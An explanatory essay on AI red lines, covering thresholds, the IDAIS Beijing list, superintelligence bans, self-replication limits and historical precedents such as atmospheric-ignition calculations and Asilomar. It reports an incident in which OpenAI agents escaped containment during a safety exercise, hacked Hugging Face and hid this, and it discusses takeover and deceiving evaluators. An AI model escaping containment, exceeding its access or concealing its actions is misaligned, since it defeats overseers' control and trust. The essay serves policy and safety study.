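# The red line in dangerous technology and how near humanity is to it

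## What "red line" means

A red line is a limit that someone announces in advance, with a consequence for whoever crosses it. The phrase comes from diplomacy. In discussions of dangerous technology, which are now mostly about artificial intelligence (AI), people use it for a point beyond which catastrophe becomes possible or humans lose control of a system they built. Scientists have proposed red lines for AI, companies have written similar limits into their safety policies, and governments have put some into law. These groups do not all mean the same thing by the phrase, so two people can agree on what AI can do and still disagree about whether it has crossed a red line.

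The best-known diplomatic example dates from August 2012, during the Syrian civil war. A reporter asked President Barack Obama whether he might use the US military to secure Syria's chemical weapons. Obama replied that a red line would be "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized", and warned of "enormous consequences" (White House, 2012). He did not specify how many weapons would count as "a whole bunch" or what the consequences would be. A year later, the Syrian government launched a large-scale chemical attack on the Damascus suburbs of Ghouta. Lewis and Tertrais (2017), in *The Thick Red Line*, judge that the United States bungled the execution of its policy after the attack, whether or not the policy itself was wise.

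*Crossing the Red Line*, by Robinson, Diehl and Pack, treats red lines as a form of coercive diplomacy and divides them into two kinds. A deterrent line protects things as they are and stays in place indefinitely, while a compellent line demands a change, usually by a deadline. Most proposed red lines for AI are deterrent, and if nobody crosses a deterrent line, that doesn't prove the line was the reason.

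A state that wants to stop a weapon must also choose whether to draw the line at making it or at using it. For nuclear weapons, Robinson and colleagues expect lines at early stages, such as the production of highly enriched uranium, even though a state that gets that far may not be seeking a bomb. Chemical weapons have no such early stage because their ingredients are also ordinary industrial chemicals, so the lines mostly fall on use. Altman and Miller describe nuclear red lines as limits on capability, beyond which a state risks a punitive response. These are the diplomatic red lines most similar to those people now propose for AI.

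A diplomat's red line is a threat, and whoever made it can still decide how to respond if someone crosses it. Many people who propose AI red lines intend a flat prohibition instead. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces AI red lines to humanitarian law and arms control, but also to the ethics of absolute constraints.

### Three uses of the phrase

Sometimes "red line" means a point of no return: the moment after which people can no longer prevent or reverse the catastrophe, whether or not they notice it. Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that this moment could come years before any AI holds political power. In one example, a laboratory has a superhuman system safely locked up, but nobody knows how to make such a system share human aims, and rivals are about to build and release their own. It is already too late, though nothing has visibly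 gone wrong, because too little time remains to convince the rivals of the danger. Kokotajlo adds that people might lose influence over the future gradually, over several years, in which case the point of no return has no exact date. Nobody sets or enforces this kind of red line, so people can only estimate where it lies and try to place their own limits well short of it.

A second use is for a level of capability that no AI system should *have*. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Western and Chinese scientists, produced the standard list in Beijing in March 2024. Under its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, so a system that can do this has crossed the line even if it has never done it.

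The phrase can also refer to a forbidden behaviour or use. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight colleagues, distinguishes what people must not do with AI from what an AI system must not do, whoever asks. For example, a law against police use of AI video surveillance restricts people, while a rule that an AI assistant must never spy through webcams, even when spying would help with a legitimate request, restricts the system. The distinction affects enforcement because authorities normally punish a forbidden use after it happens, but can demand that a developer design out a forbidden behaviour before release.

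Even careful documents mix these meanings. Three of the five IDAIS lines concern what a system can do, the line on power seeking concerns what a system does, and the line on weapons concerns how much a system adds to what other people can do. National rules mostly concern use. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union, that host no developer of the most capable models. Prohibitions there address what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, so enforcement has to wait for harm. A country that "has red lines for AI" has therefore usually banned some application without limiting how capable a model may become.

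### Absolute lines and conditional thresholds

Suppose a company trains a model, Heron, and tests show that it can guide a biology student with no laboratory experience through making a dangerous virus. Whether the company has a problem, and what it must do next, depends on the type of limit it works under. The definitions in the table come from *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), which gave them to 166 experts before asking for their views. All of these limits are thresholds in the broad sense, meaning points fixed in advance above which extra measures become necessary.

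| Kind of limit | What defines it | What settles the matter for Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Risk threshold | The probability and severity of harm | The estimated chance that Heron contributes to an outbreak, and the likely number of deaths |
| Capability threshold | Model capabilities and adequate mitigations | Whether Heron has the ability and, if so, whether the company's protective measures are good enough |
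| Red line | Unacceptable model capabilities, regardless of mitigations | Whether Heron has the ability |
| Training compute threshold | The computational resources used in training | The number of operations the company spent on training Heron |

Suppose that a red line and a capability threshold are both set at exactly the level Heron has reached. Under the red line, the company must halt development and withdraw the model until the ability is gone. A filter that blocks 999 out of every 1,000 dangerous requests does not lift this requirement, because the rule applies to the ability itself, which Heron still has.

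Under the capability threshold, the company may continue if it adds safeguards, which are measures that lower the risk without lowering the capability. It could install that filter, restrict the biology functions to laboratories it has vetted, and guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run without any filter). The question is then whether those measures are enough. If no safeguards would be enough, a conditional rule may also lead to a pause, as several company frameworks already provide. The two rules lead to different outcomes only when someone can make a plausible case that the safeguards work.

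Schuett and colleagues caution that "red line" has no universally accepted definition. Their own definition covers only capabilities, so it leaves out the webcam rule and every ban on a use. The meaning of "capability threshold" is also unsettled. Some practitioners use it for a level of ability paired with the right mitigations, while others could read it as the level alone, with mitigations as the response. OpenAI's safety framework has used "risk thresholds" for what other sources call capability thresholds. The clearest usage separates the ability from the response. A capability threshold is then a level of ability that requires stronger safeguards but does not by itself require developers to stop, and a red line is an ability, behaviour or use that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards.

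Compute thresholds serve a narrower purpose. Computation is easy to count, but it only roughly indicates what a model can do. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold at 10²⁵ operations, and Heron could fall below it and still be a competent virology tutor.

People want an absolute line, even though Heron's knowledge might also help vaccine makers, mostly because safeguards can fail and a company with a product to sell is a poor judge of whether its own are adequate. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a former researcher at a leading AI company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Other researchers interviewed worried that a line drawn too early would handicap beneficial work. Sir Peter Westmacott, a former British ambassador to Washington, described a similar problem in diplomacy,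 complaining in The New European that whoever draws a red line comes under pressure to act on it even if circumstances have changed.

Another interviewee raised a more technical objection: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger that prompted it. This seems right for runaway self-improvement, where even a compiler (a program that translates and optimises code) does a little of what would be banned. The objection is weaker against a rule about viruses, where the ability is closely tied to the harm, but even that rule is hard to word. The World Economic Forum article concedes that "advising on weapons of mass destruction" is difficult to define, since what counts as effective advice depends on what the user already knows. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, suggests setting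 two boundaries, one for what is definitely acceptable and one for what is definitely not, then working through cases until the grey area between them is negligible.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Now suppose the company trains Heron to refuse every request about dangerous viruses. This changes its propensity but not its capability. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. If Heron always refuses, it complies with a red line on behaviour but is still over a red line on capability. "Alignment" also names a propensity, the tendency to use one's capabilities in line with human intentions.

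A single cut-off is enough for measuring a capability, because more of it means better performance, but a propensity can be too weak or too strong. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) illustrates this with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. These are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average, so a system trying to maximise its winnings should take the second option. An overly cautious system takes the $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500, though both may be able to do the arithmetic. The paper's model therefore gives each test item a lower and an upper bound, and a system does well when its propensity falls between them. Among systems with similar capabilities, differences in propensity led to predictable differences in performance.

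Propensities are also easier to change than capabilities. Romero and colleagues describe shifting a language model along a scale from −3 to +3 by changing only its instructions. A model that behaves well in a test is therefore less reassuring than one that is incapable of the harmful behaviour, because the next user may write different instructions.

A test of either kind is called an evaluation. Testers use prompting, tools or extra training to bring out a model's full ability, which is called elicitation, because a test done with too little effort can make a dangerous model look harmless. They often aim to rule out a capability by showing that the model is below the threshold. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that current tests cannot yet do this reliably for a given harmful capability or behaviour, and that the worst behaviour testers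 find is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do. A developer that cannot rule a capability out may choose to treat the threshold as reached. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies did this in 2025, adding safeguards before release because they could not rule out that new models could help novices develop biological weapons. When a company announces that a model has reached a threshold, it can therefore mean that the capability has not been ruled out, which is a much weaker claim than that it has been demonstrated. Some developers also set a lower warning line to give themselves time to respond before a model reaches the threshold.

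For misuse, the usual measure is uplift, or how much more a person can achieve with the model than with the other means available. If 30 out of 100 students could complete some step with a search engine and 35 could with Heron, the uplift is five percentage points, however impressive Heron's answers look. Bengio and colleagues define an uplift study as this kind of comparison, against a baseline such as internet access without AI.

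A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at the time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) does not define the frontier by a fixed model size or amount of computation, because the frontier moves as the technology advances. A red line does not move, so Heron could drop out of the frontier within a year, as better models overtake it, and still be as dangerous as on the day the company finished it. Whether a system crosses a red line also depends on its tools and permissions. This matters most for agents, which are AI systems that carry out complex tasks with little or no human oversight, for instance by running programs or acting on the web. A model that can only describe a cyberattack may be able to carry one out once someone connects it to the right software.

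The most serious proposed lines concern automated AI research, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. Their proponents fear that this would quickly lead to superintelligence, AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, before anyone knows how to control it.

To judge a claim that AI has crossed a red line, or is about to, a reader first needs to know which line the speaker means and whether it forbids an ability or only requires safeguards for it. The reader also needs to know how the people who drew the line chose that level, and what test determines which side of it a model is on. If the model is still short of the line, the remaining questions are how far off it is and how quickly the gap is closing.

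## Choosing which danger the line should mark

People who propose red lines have different dangers in mind. Some want to stop any technology that could destroy civilization. Others want to stop superintelligence, a few abilities such as self-copying, or particular uses such as social scoring. The broader the danger, the harder it is to write a rule that someone could test a real system against.

### Technologies that destroy civilization by default

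The broadest candidate is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "black ball" in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones do moderate harm or mix harm with benefit. Humanity hasn't drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and a technology can't be uninvented once it has been drawn.

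The hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. If technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, which is roughly the world today, states can't reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something highly illegal, and they have no dependable way to solve global problems together when their security is at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so badly hurt them too. Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade.

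Bostrom distinguishes four ways this could happen:

| Type | How the devastation comes about | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people are enough | "Easy nukes": anyone can build a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong reasons to use a destructive ability | "Safe first strike": whichever superpower launches first survives almost unharmed |
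| 2b | A great many people each gain from doing slight damage, which adds up | "Worse global warming": temperatures rise by 15 or 20°C instead of 3°C |
| 0 | People go ahead because the benefits seem to outweigh the risks, and they are wrong | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment turns the planet into strange matter |

For Type 1, Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an "apocalyptic residual" that no punishment would deter. In a world of 8 billion that is over 8,000 people, and civilization could not survive if each of them destroyed a city. Changing half of these people's minds would help little, because nobody knows how many malicious users a future weapon would need to devastate civilization. Bostrom suggests spreading the probability for that number evenly over several powers of ten. Halving the residual shrinks it by only 0.3 of a power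 of ten, so the risk falls by about 10% if the uncertainty covers three powers of ten and 5% if it covers six. This is an argument for controlling the technology, or for watching everybody, a remedy Bostrom explores at length.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Many people see a trend behind it, in which small groups can do more and more damage with bombs, germs or hacking. The economist Robin Hanson doubts this trend in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, because he has yet to see a data series that shows it for any of these harms. His complaint seems fair for a gradual trend but weaker against a black ball, which could come from a discovery that couldn't have been predicted from earlier data. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, gives the example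 of Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and was sure that the atomic bomb would never go off.

Ćirković objects to the urn metaphor itself. *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* argues that Bostrom treats invention as essentially random, and that luck is notoriously hard to prove. Because technologies build on one another, Ćirković would map them in advance, find the black balls and leave them in the urn. A good car mechanic similarly knows which groups of parts tend to fail without monitoring every part. Bostrom does allow that some balls might give clues to their colour before anyone draws them.

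But a map of dangers can include only those its makers understand. Nielsen imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands of magnesium, where fire is practically unknown. The inhabitants would have no reason to suspect that the ground could burn until they had learned a good deal of chemistry, and that same knowledge would let them set it alight with a little oxygen and a spark.

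Nielsen also describes an opposite view, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", that such capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear. Someone who has to draw a line can't wait for this dispute to end. The line "nothing that destroys civilization by default" is defined by an outcome, and nobody can test a technology for that outcome without risking it. The other candidates are guesses about where the danger lies, and most are specific enough to argue about.

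### Superintelligence and loss of control

Superintelligence is the best-known guess at which danger the line should mark. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. His argument is a reason to think improvement could feed on itself, but it doesn't establish how fast this would go, since each improvement might be harder to find than the one before.

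The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on this problem for over two decades, holds the starkest position. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) concludes that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding, the expected outcome is human extinction. The argument has four steps: AI progress won't stop at the human level, a superintelligence will very probably pursue goals, those goals will very probably be wrong, and a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal. To support the first step, MIRI notes that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and that the program AlphaGo Zero took three days to go from knowing nothing about the board game Go to being able to beat any human.

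Go is a favourable example, because a program can play millions of games against itself and the winner is always clear. Mathematics and programming also allow quick automatic checks, but running a company or a war does not. The third step is probably the most disputed, since it depends on how well developers can shape a system's goals.

Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, thinks the emphasis on control is misplaced, and that the power a superintelligence gives its user or itself matters more. A perfectly obedient system could still do enormous damage on behalf of a dictator or a doomsday cult. If Nielsen is right, a red line against *losing control* of AI would miss much of the danger, while a line against superintelligence would cover both loss of control and misuse.

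The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, has drawn that line in a petition to prohibit the development of superintelligence, which it defines as AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" (CBS News, *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*). A draft bill from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes the conditions for lifting the prohibition: broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Because good enough safeguards could end the ban, it is closer to a very demanding capability threshold than to an absolute red line.

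People could also lose control of weaker systems first. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, looking for answers to their assignment. They tried to hide this, and acknowledged to one another that it broke their supervisors' instructions. None of these agents was superintelligent, so the incident would not have crossed a red line drawn at superintelligence.

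### Named abilities and forbidden uses

The Beijing statement of March 2024 avoids the word "superintelligence" altogether and names five narrower things. Under the IDAIS text, no AI system should:

- be capable of reproducing or upgrading itself unless people expressly agree and help, whether it makes an exact copy or builds a new system that is at least about as able;
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence;
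- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions;
- be able to carry out cyberattacks autonomously that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross any of the other four lines.

The line on deception is there to protect the others, because a good result on a test for weapons or cyberattack means very little if the system can reliably hide what it is capable of. The scientists also said developers should have to show convincingly that their systems won't cross the lines, and they wanted people to work out how to test for each line before there was any meaningful risk of crossing it.

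The newsletter *AI Safety in China #13* counts 24 signatories, among them Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs. The scientists presented the lines to senior Chinese officials the next day, and the officials were enthusiastic, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account from the Western side of the meeting. Their enthusiasm was not a commitment, and later campaigns, including the Global Call for AI Red Lines, have asked governments for binding agreements.

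Zeng, Guan and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, find the Beijing list "somewhat ad hoc" because it has no theory behind it. They start from a sequence in which something triggers a failure, the AI begins to cause harm, and the harm grows into a catastrophe. To interrupt the sequence at each stage, they propose four lines. Under these, AI must not bypass effective human oversight, help anyone take mass action against people without their consent, change the operating rules of infrastructure without authorisation, or independently research technologies that don't benefit humanity.

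This is tidier, and it adds a kind of danger that the Beijing list leaves out, such as a government or an individual using AI for mass surveillance. But Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that somebody still has to define "critical decisions", say when society has consented, and specify which technologies are not beneficial. Each of these is harder than determining whether a system has carried out a cyberattack.

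When the same dialogues met in London in 2026, the signatories warned that people with minimal technical skill would have some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). This warning is about what AI enables people to do, so it is much closer to Bostrom's easy nukes than the Beijing line on cyberattack, which is about a system that attacks on its own.

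Laws against particular uses of AI set red lines that protect people's rights rather than prevent catastrophe. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans, among other things, social scoring, AI that manipulates people into seriously harmful decisions, and the mass scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. It also bans software that infers employees' or pupils' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Companies that break these rules risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Zeng and colleagues complain that the Act does not explicitly address existential threats. Other parts of the Act require makers of the largest models to assess and reduce serious risks, but they don't prohibit any specific ability.

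### Three tests of a good line

The World Economic Forum article by Russell and colleagues lists three properties of an ideal red line, which can be used to compare these candidates. *Clarity* means that the forbidden behaviour is well defined and measurable. *Obvious unacceptability* means that a violation would be a severe harm that society plainly regards as out of bounds. *Universality* means that the line applies in the same way across contexts, places and times. Several of the article's own examples do not fully meet these criteria. A rule against defamation, for instance, is not universal because countries define defamation differently.

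"No superintelligence" does badly on clarity. A law against dangerous AI has to define what makes an AI dangerous, and an attempt from September 2026 shows how hard this is. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill in the US Congress, gives two definitions. One covers any system whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans across "a broad range of domains or tasks". That bar is far lower than the petition's, and a prosecutor could plausibly apply it to models that were already on sale. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quotes yet another definition from Sanders' office, in which the ban covers systems that "surpass" human intelligence.

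The other definition covers systems capable enough to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". This describes the danger directly, but only the disaster itself would prove conclusively that a system had this ability. Inspectors would have to infer it from lesser abilities, which would then become the red line in practice. According to Axios, the sponsors had not released the bill's full text when they announced it, so later wording may be more precise.

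The line only partly meets the standard of obvious unacceptability. Human extinction would indisputably be a severe harm, but people disagree about whether superintelligence would lead to it. According to MIRI, the leading AI companies openly aim to build AI that can do anything a human can. The petition's own conditions also imply that superintelligence could one day be acceptable. The line therefore doesn't yet meet the part of the test that requires a settled social norm.

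It does better on universality. "All humans" is a much steadier benchmark than "the best model of last year", and whether a system outperforms all humans doesn't depend on the country. People in different countries also share the concern. In MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), Yi Zeng, the lead author of the critique of the Beijing list, tells a panel with Sanders that there is no scientific evidence that superintelligence can be kept safe enough, and no practical way to do it. But a line can be universal in form long before governments agree on it. Other Chinese advisers want limits because of unemployment and data security, as Ji reports in *Job fears, security risks spark call for Chinese government ‘red lines’*.

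Under the World Economic Forum's version of "no autonomous replication", AI systems must not autonomously create copies of themselves. The strength of this line is its clarity, because testers can put a model in a sealed-off computer system, give it the opportunity to copy itself, and see whether a second copy ends up running somewhere else.

There are still gaps. Many ordinary products let an AI agent start more instances of the same model to share the work, and a drafter would have to say whether these count as copies. The Beijing wording also covers any system that is *able* to copy itself, which depends partly on whether the system can access its own weights. It extends the ban to new systems of "similar or greater abilities", which brings back the problem of measuring general ability, and self-improvement is even harder to measure.

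Replication passes the second test only when it is unauthorised. Companies copy software all the time, for backups or to serve more customers, and a copy in itself hurts nobody. Most people would find it unacceptable for a system to spread against the wishes of whoever is responsible for it, because shutting down one machine would no longer stop it. The line therefore depends heavily on what "unauthorised" means. The Beijing text requires "explicit human approval" without saying whose, so approval from a criminal who downloads a model and tells it to spread would count.

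Universality is less of a problem. Whether a file has been copied doesn't depend on the country, and the rule doesn't go out of date when better models appear. This line passes, apart from the question of who may give permission.

"No autonomous replication" is therefore the better rule, but it marks a lesser danger. A model could help someone build a devastating weapon without ever copying itself, and one that copied itself to a thousand servers might not be competent enough to do much there. The case for drawing the line at replication is that uncontrolled copying would make many other failures harder to reverse, and that inspectors could look for it.

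### Whether there is an edge to draw a line at

Many people object that AI ability grows gradually and unevenly, so there is no point at which a system becomes dangerous. They are right, at least, that the growth is uneven. MIRI itself expects weaker AIs to have a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills, and prefers not to think in terms of "human-level" AI.

Suppose a later version of Heron outperforms every human at 95 out of 100 cognitive tasks, including programming, persuasion and weapons design, but does badly at the other five, such as judging whether a joke is funny. Lawyers could argue for years about whether 95 is "essentially all". But Heron's ability to judge jokes doesn't affect how dangerous it is, and it may have become dangerous when it outperformed humans at only 60 of the tasks. The objection therefore works well against a line defined by *general* intelligence, because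 only some of the tasks in that definition matter for safety.

The objection that danger is a matter of degree works less well against narrower lines. Bostrom describes a case in which five semi-skilled people need a year to build one bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons. Civilization might not quite count as vulnerable in that case, since most cities would probably survive. If the same team could spend the year making a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, civilization would probably be gone within a few years. Ease and destructiveness both vary smoothly, and nobody could confidently classify some of the cases in between, but these two clearly fall on different sides of the line.

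Danger can also have a sharp threshold when ability does not. Suppose 1,000 unauthorised copies of a model are running on hijacked servers, and defenders find and delete each copy within a week. If each copy makes an average of 0.9 new ones before it is deleted, about four are left after a year. If each makes 1.1, there are about 142,000. A small improvement in the model or a small lapse by the defenders could turn the first outcome into the second. Similarly, Nielsen points out that whether a pathogen can cause a pandemic depends on how much immunity people already have. Because the threshold moves as the world's defences change, it is difficult to write into a rule that should hold for all time.

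Another reply is that a useful line doesn't need a natural edge. Legislators set speed limits and the age of adulthood by convention, even though driving doesn't suddenly become dangerous at 51 kilometres per hour and people don't suddenly mature at eighteen. A fixed number tells everyone what the rule is and avoids a new argument in each case. I think this reply mostly succeeds, as long as the chosen measure rises and falls with the danger and the line leaves room for error.

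The room for error matters because AI can pass through the human range quickly. According to MIRI, Go programs went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest.

### Drawing the line too early

A generous margin also has drawbacks. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several fairly coherent paragraphs. It withheld the largest version because it worried that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, and released increasingly large versions over the following months. In August two recent graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a replica of the full model. OpenAI released the original in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

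OpenAI never called GPT-2 a red line, but it treated the model as too dangerous to release and turned out to be wrong. As a result, outside researchers could not properly check the company's results for nine months. The replica of GPT-2 also showed that one company's restraint causes little delay when others can do the same work cheaply. The most lasting damage was probably to credibility, as people still bring up GPT-2 to dismiss warnings about newer models.

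In 2023, an open letter called on all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. A draft bill from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders quotes the letter. The labs didn't pause, and they have since trained far more capable models without a catastrophe. The letter asked for time to prepare and did not predict that the next model would be fatal, but "more powerful than GPT-4" was easy to mistake for a claim about where the danger begins.

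But anyone who waits for proof will tend to draw the line too late. Nielsen gives three reasons why nobody can make a conclusive case in advance for catastrophe from superintelligence. First, if people can describe a route to disaster in detail, finding it didn't take superhuman intelligence. Second, a convincing argument would lead people to act and so avert the disaster. Third, the most direct way to convince anyone is to publish a workable recipe, which responsible people won't do.

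The harm from drawing a line early depends a lot on how easily people can undo it. OpenAI could release GPT-2 whenever it liked, and the 2023 letter asked for a pause of at least six months, after which labs could have resumed. The petition against superintelligence sets no end date. If it is wrong about the danger, the world would go without the benefits of superintelligence until scientists reached a consensus and the public agreed, which could take decades. But a line drawn too late could not be corrected if the petition is right.

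## Danger points set in advance for nuclear bombs, gene splicing and mirror life

Scientists have sometimes identified a danger before anyone could cause it. Physicists on the atomic bomb project calculated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the air. Geneticists in the 1970s couldn't calculate their risk, so they ranked experiments by how bad an accident might be and asked for stronger containment for the worse ones. In 2024, a group of biologists urged their colleagues to stop working toward mirror bacteria while making one was still at least a decade away.

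### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked a small group at Berkeley, California, what an atomic bomb would do to the air around it. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei can release energy if they fuse. Nuclei repel one another, so they fuse readily only at very high temperatures. Teller worried that the bomb would supply enough heat to start fusion, and that the first fusions would heat the air next to them and spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere.

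J. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon headed the Los Alamos laboratory, took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile Hans Bethe, later the laboratory's chief theorist, did a first calculation. In a 1991 interview with Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled finding the reaction "just incredibly unlikely". Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out a fuller calculation in a classified report, LA-602, in August 1946, a year after Trinity, the first nuclear test.

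Their argument compares two rates, as Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain. Fusion puts energy into the hot air, and radiation takes it out. The heat strips electrons from their atoms, and the electrons give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so their energy escapes and doesn't heat the next layer of air. For each temperature, the three physicists calculated:

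safety factor = energy radiated per second ÷ energy produced per second

The reaction can sustain itself only if the ratio of energy the air radiates to energy it produces falls below 1. The lowest calculated ratio was about 1.6, at a temperature of over 100 billion degrees. At lower temperatures the ratio was much higher.

A factor of 1.6 looks small, especially since nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Where the physicists were unsure, they deliberately overestimated the danger. They assumed, for example, that nuclei with enough energy to overcome their repulsion would react every time they touched. They also had a second margin, because a bomb heats the air to only a few million degrees. LA-602, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, puts the size of the bomb needed to make it hot enough at more than 1,000 cubic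 metres, the volume of a cube ten metres on each side. Even then, the electrons would lose more energy to the light passing through such a large fireball, and the reaction would die out.

The conclusion has held up. In the early 1950s, scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory used a purpose-built accelerator to measure the fusion of nitrogen nuclei, and found it less likely than the report had assumed. For security reasons, some of them were not told directly why the data mattered. In 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, about 2,500 times as powerful as Trinity, without igniting the atmosphere.

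Roger Batzel, the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, had the calculation redone on modern computers in 1975. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975) describes a simulated 375-megaton explosion in air whose nitrogen was far more reactive than real nitrogen. The reactions stopped after adding less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy. Batzel called ignition "completely impossible".

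### The "three in a million" limit

Many people have heard a different version, in which the physicists accepted a small chance of destroying the world. It comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. The figure is still well known, probably because it resembles the tolerable-risk limits that people now propose for AI. Horgan retells it as one in three million, a ninth of Buck's figure.

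Bethe rejected the story in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1976, writing that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". LA-602 supports Bethe to the extent that it contains a ratio of energies and no probability of disaster. Bethe also thought Compton had never seen the calculations. If so, the doubt may have been Compton's own.

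But it's less clear that the physicists *knew* in July 1945 that ignition was impossible. Bethe said in 1991 that they had been certain. But Wiescher and Langanke write that nobody could call ignition impossible without measurements of nitrogen fusion, and LA-602 ends by recommending further work. The physicists could sensibly have given a probability that they had made a mistake, such as leaving out a reaction. They did leave out the one in which neutrons from a nuclear explosion turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14. By the 1960s, weapons tests had doubled the share of carbon-14 in the atmosphere. This reaction could not have set the air alight, but its omission shows that a careful analysis can be incomplete.

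The best protection against such a mistake is a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. Bethe gave one in the *Bulletin* in 1946. He argued that nuclear reactions in the material around a bomb would be less frequent than in stars, where they are already extremely slow. The sun would need several million years to use up its carbon.

A few physicists and their superiors made the decision among themselves. In Germany, the same question reached Hitler. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs that the physicist Werner Heisenberg would not say for certain that a chain reaction could be kept under control, and that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the possibility that the earth under his rule might become a glowing star.

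### Matching containment to the estimated hazard

Geneticists had no such equation when, in the early 1970s, they learned to make recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different species, and to grow it in bacteria. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned to object that nobody could predict what would happen if such DNA got into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg put the work on hold.

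By 1973 other researchers had put genes for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, and in July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop two types of experiment. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes one as giving bacteria a resistance they did not already have, and the other as linking genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that can move between bacteria. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, all of them observed the moratorium.

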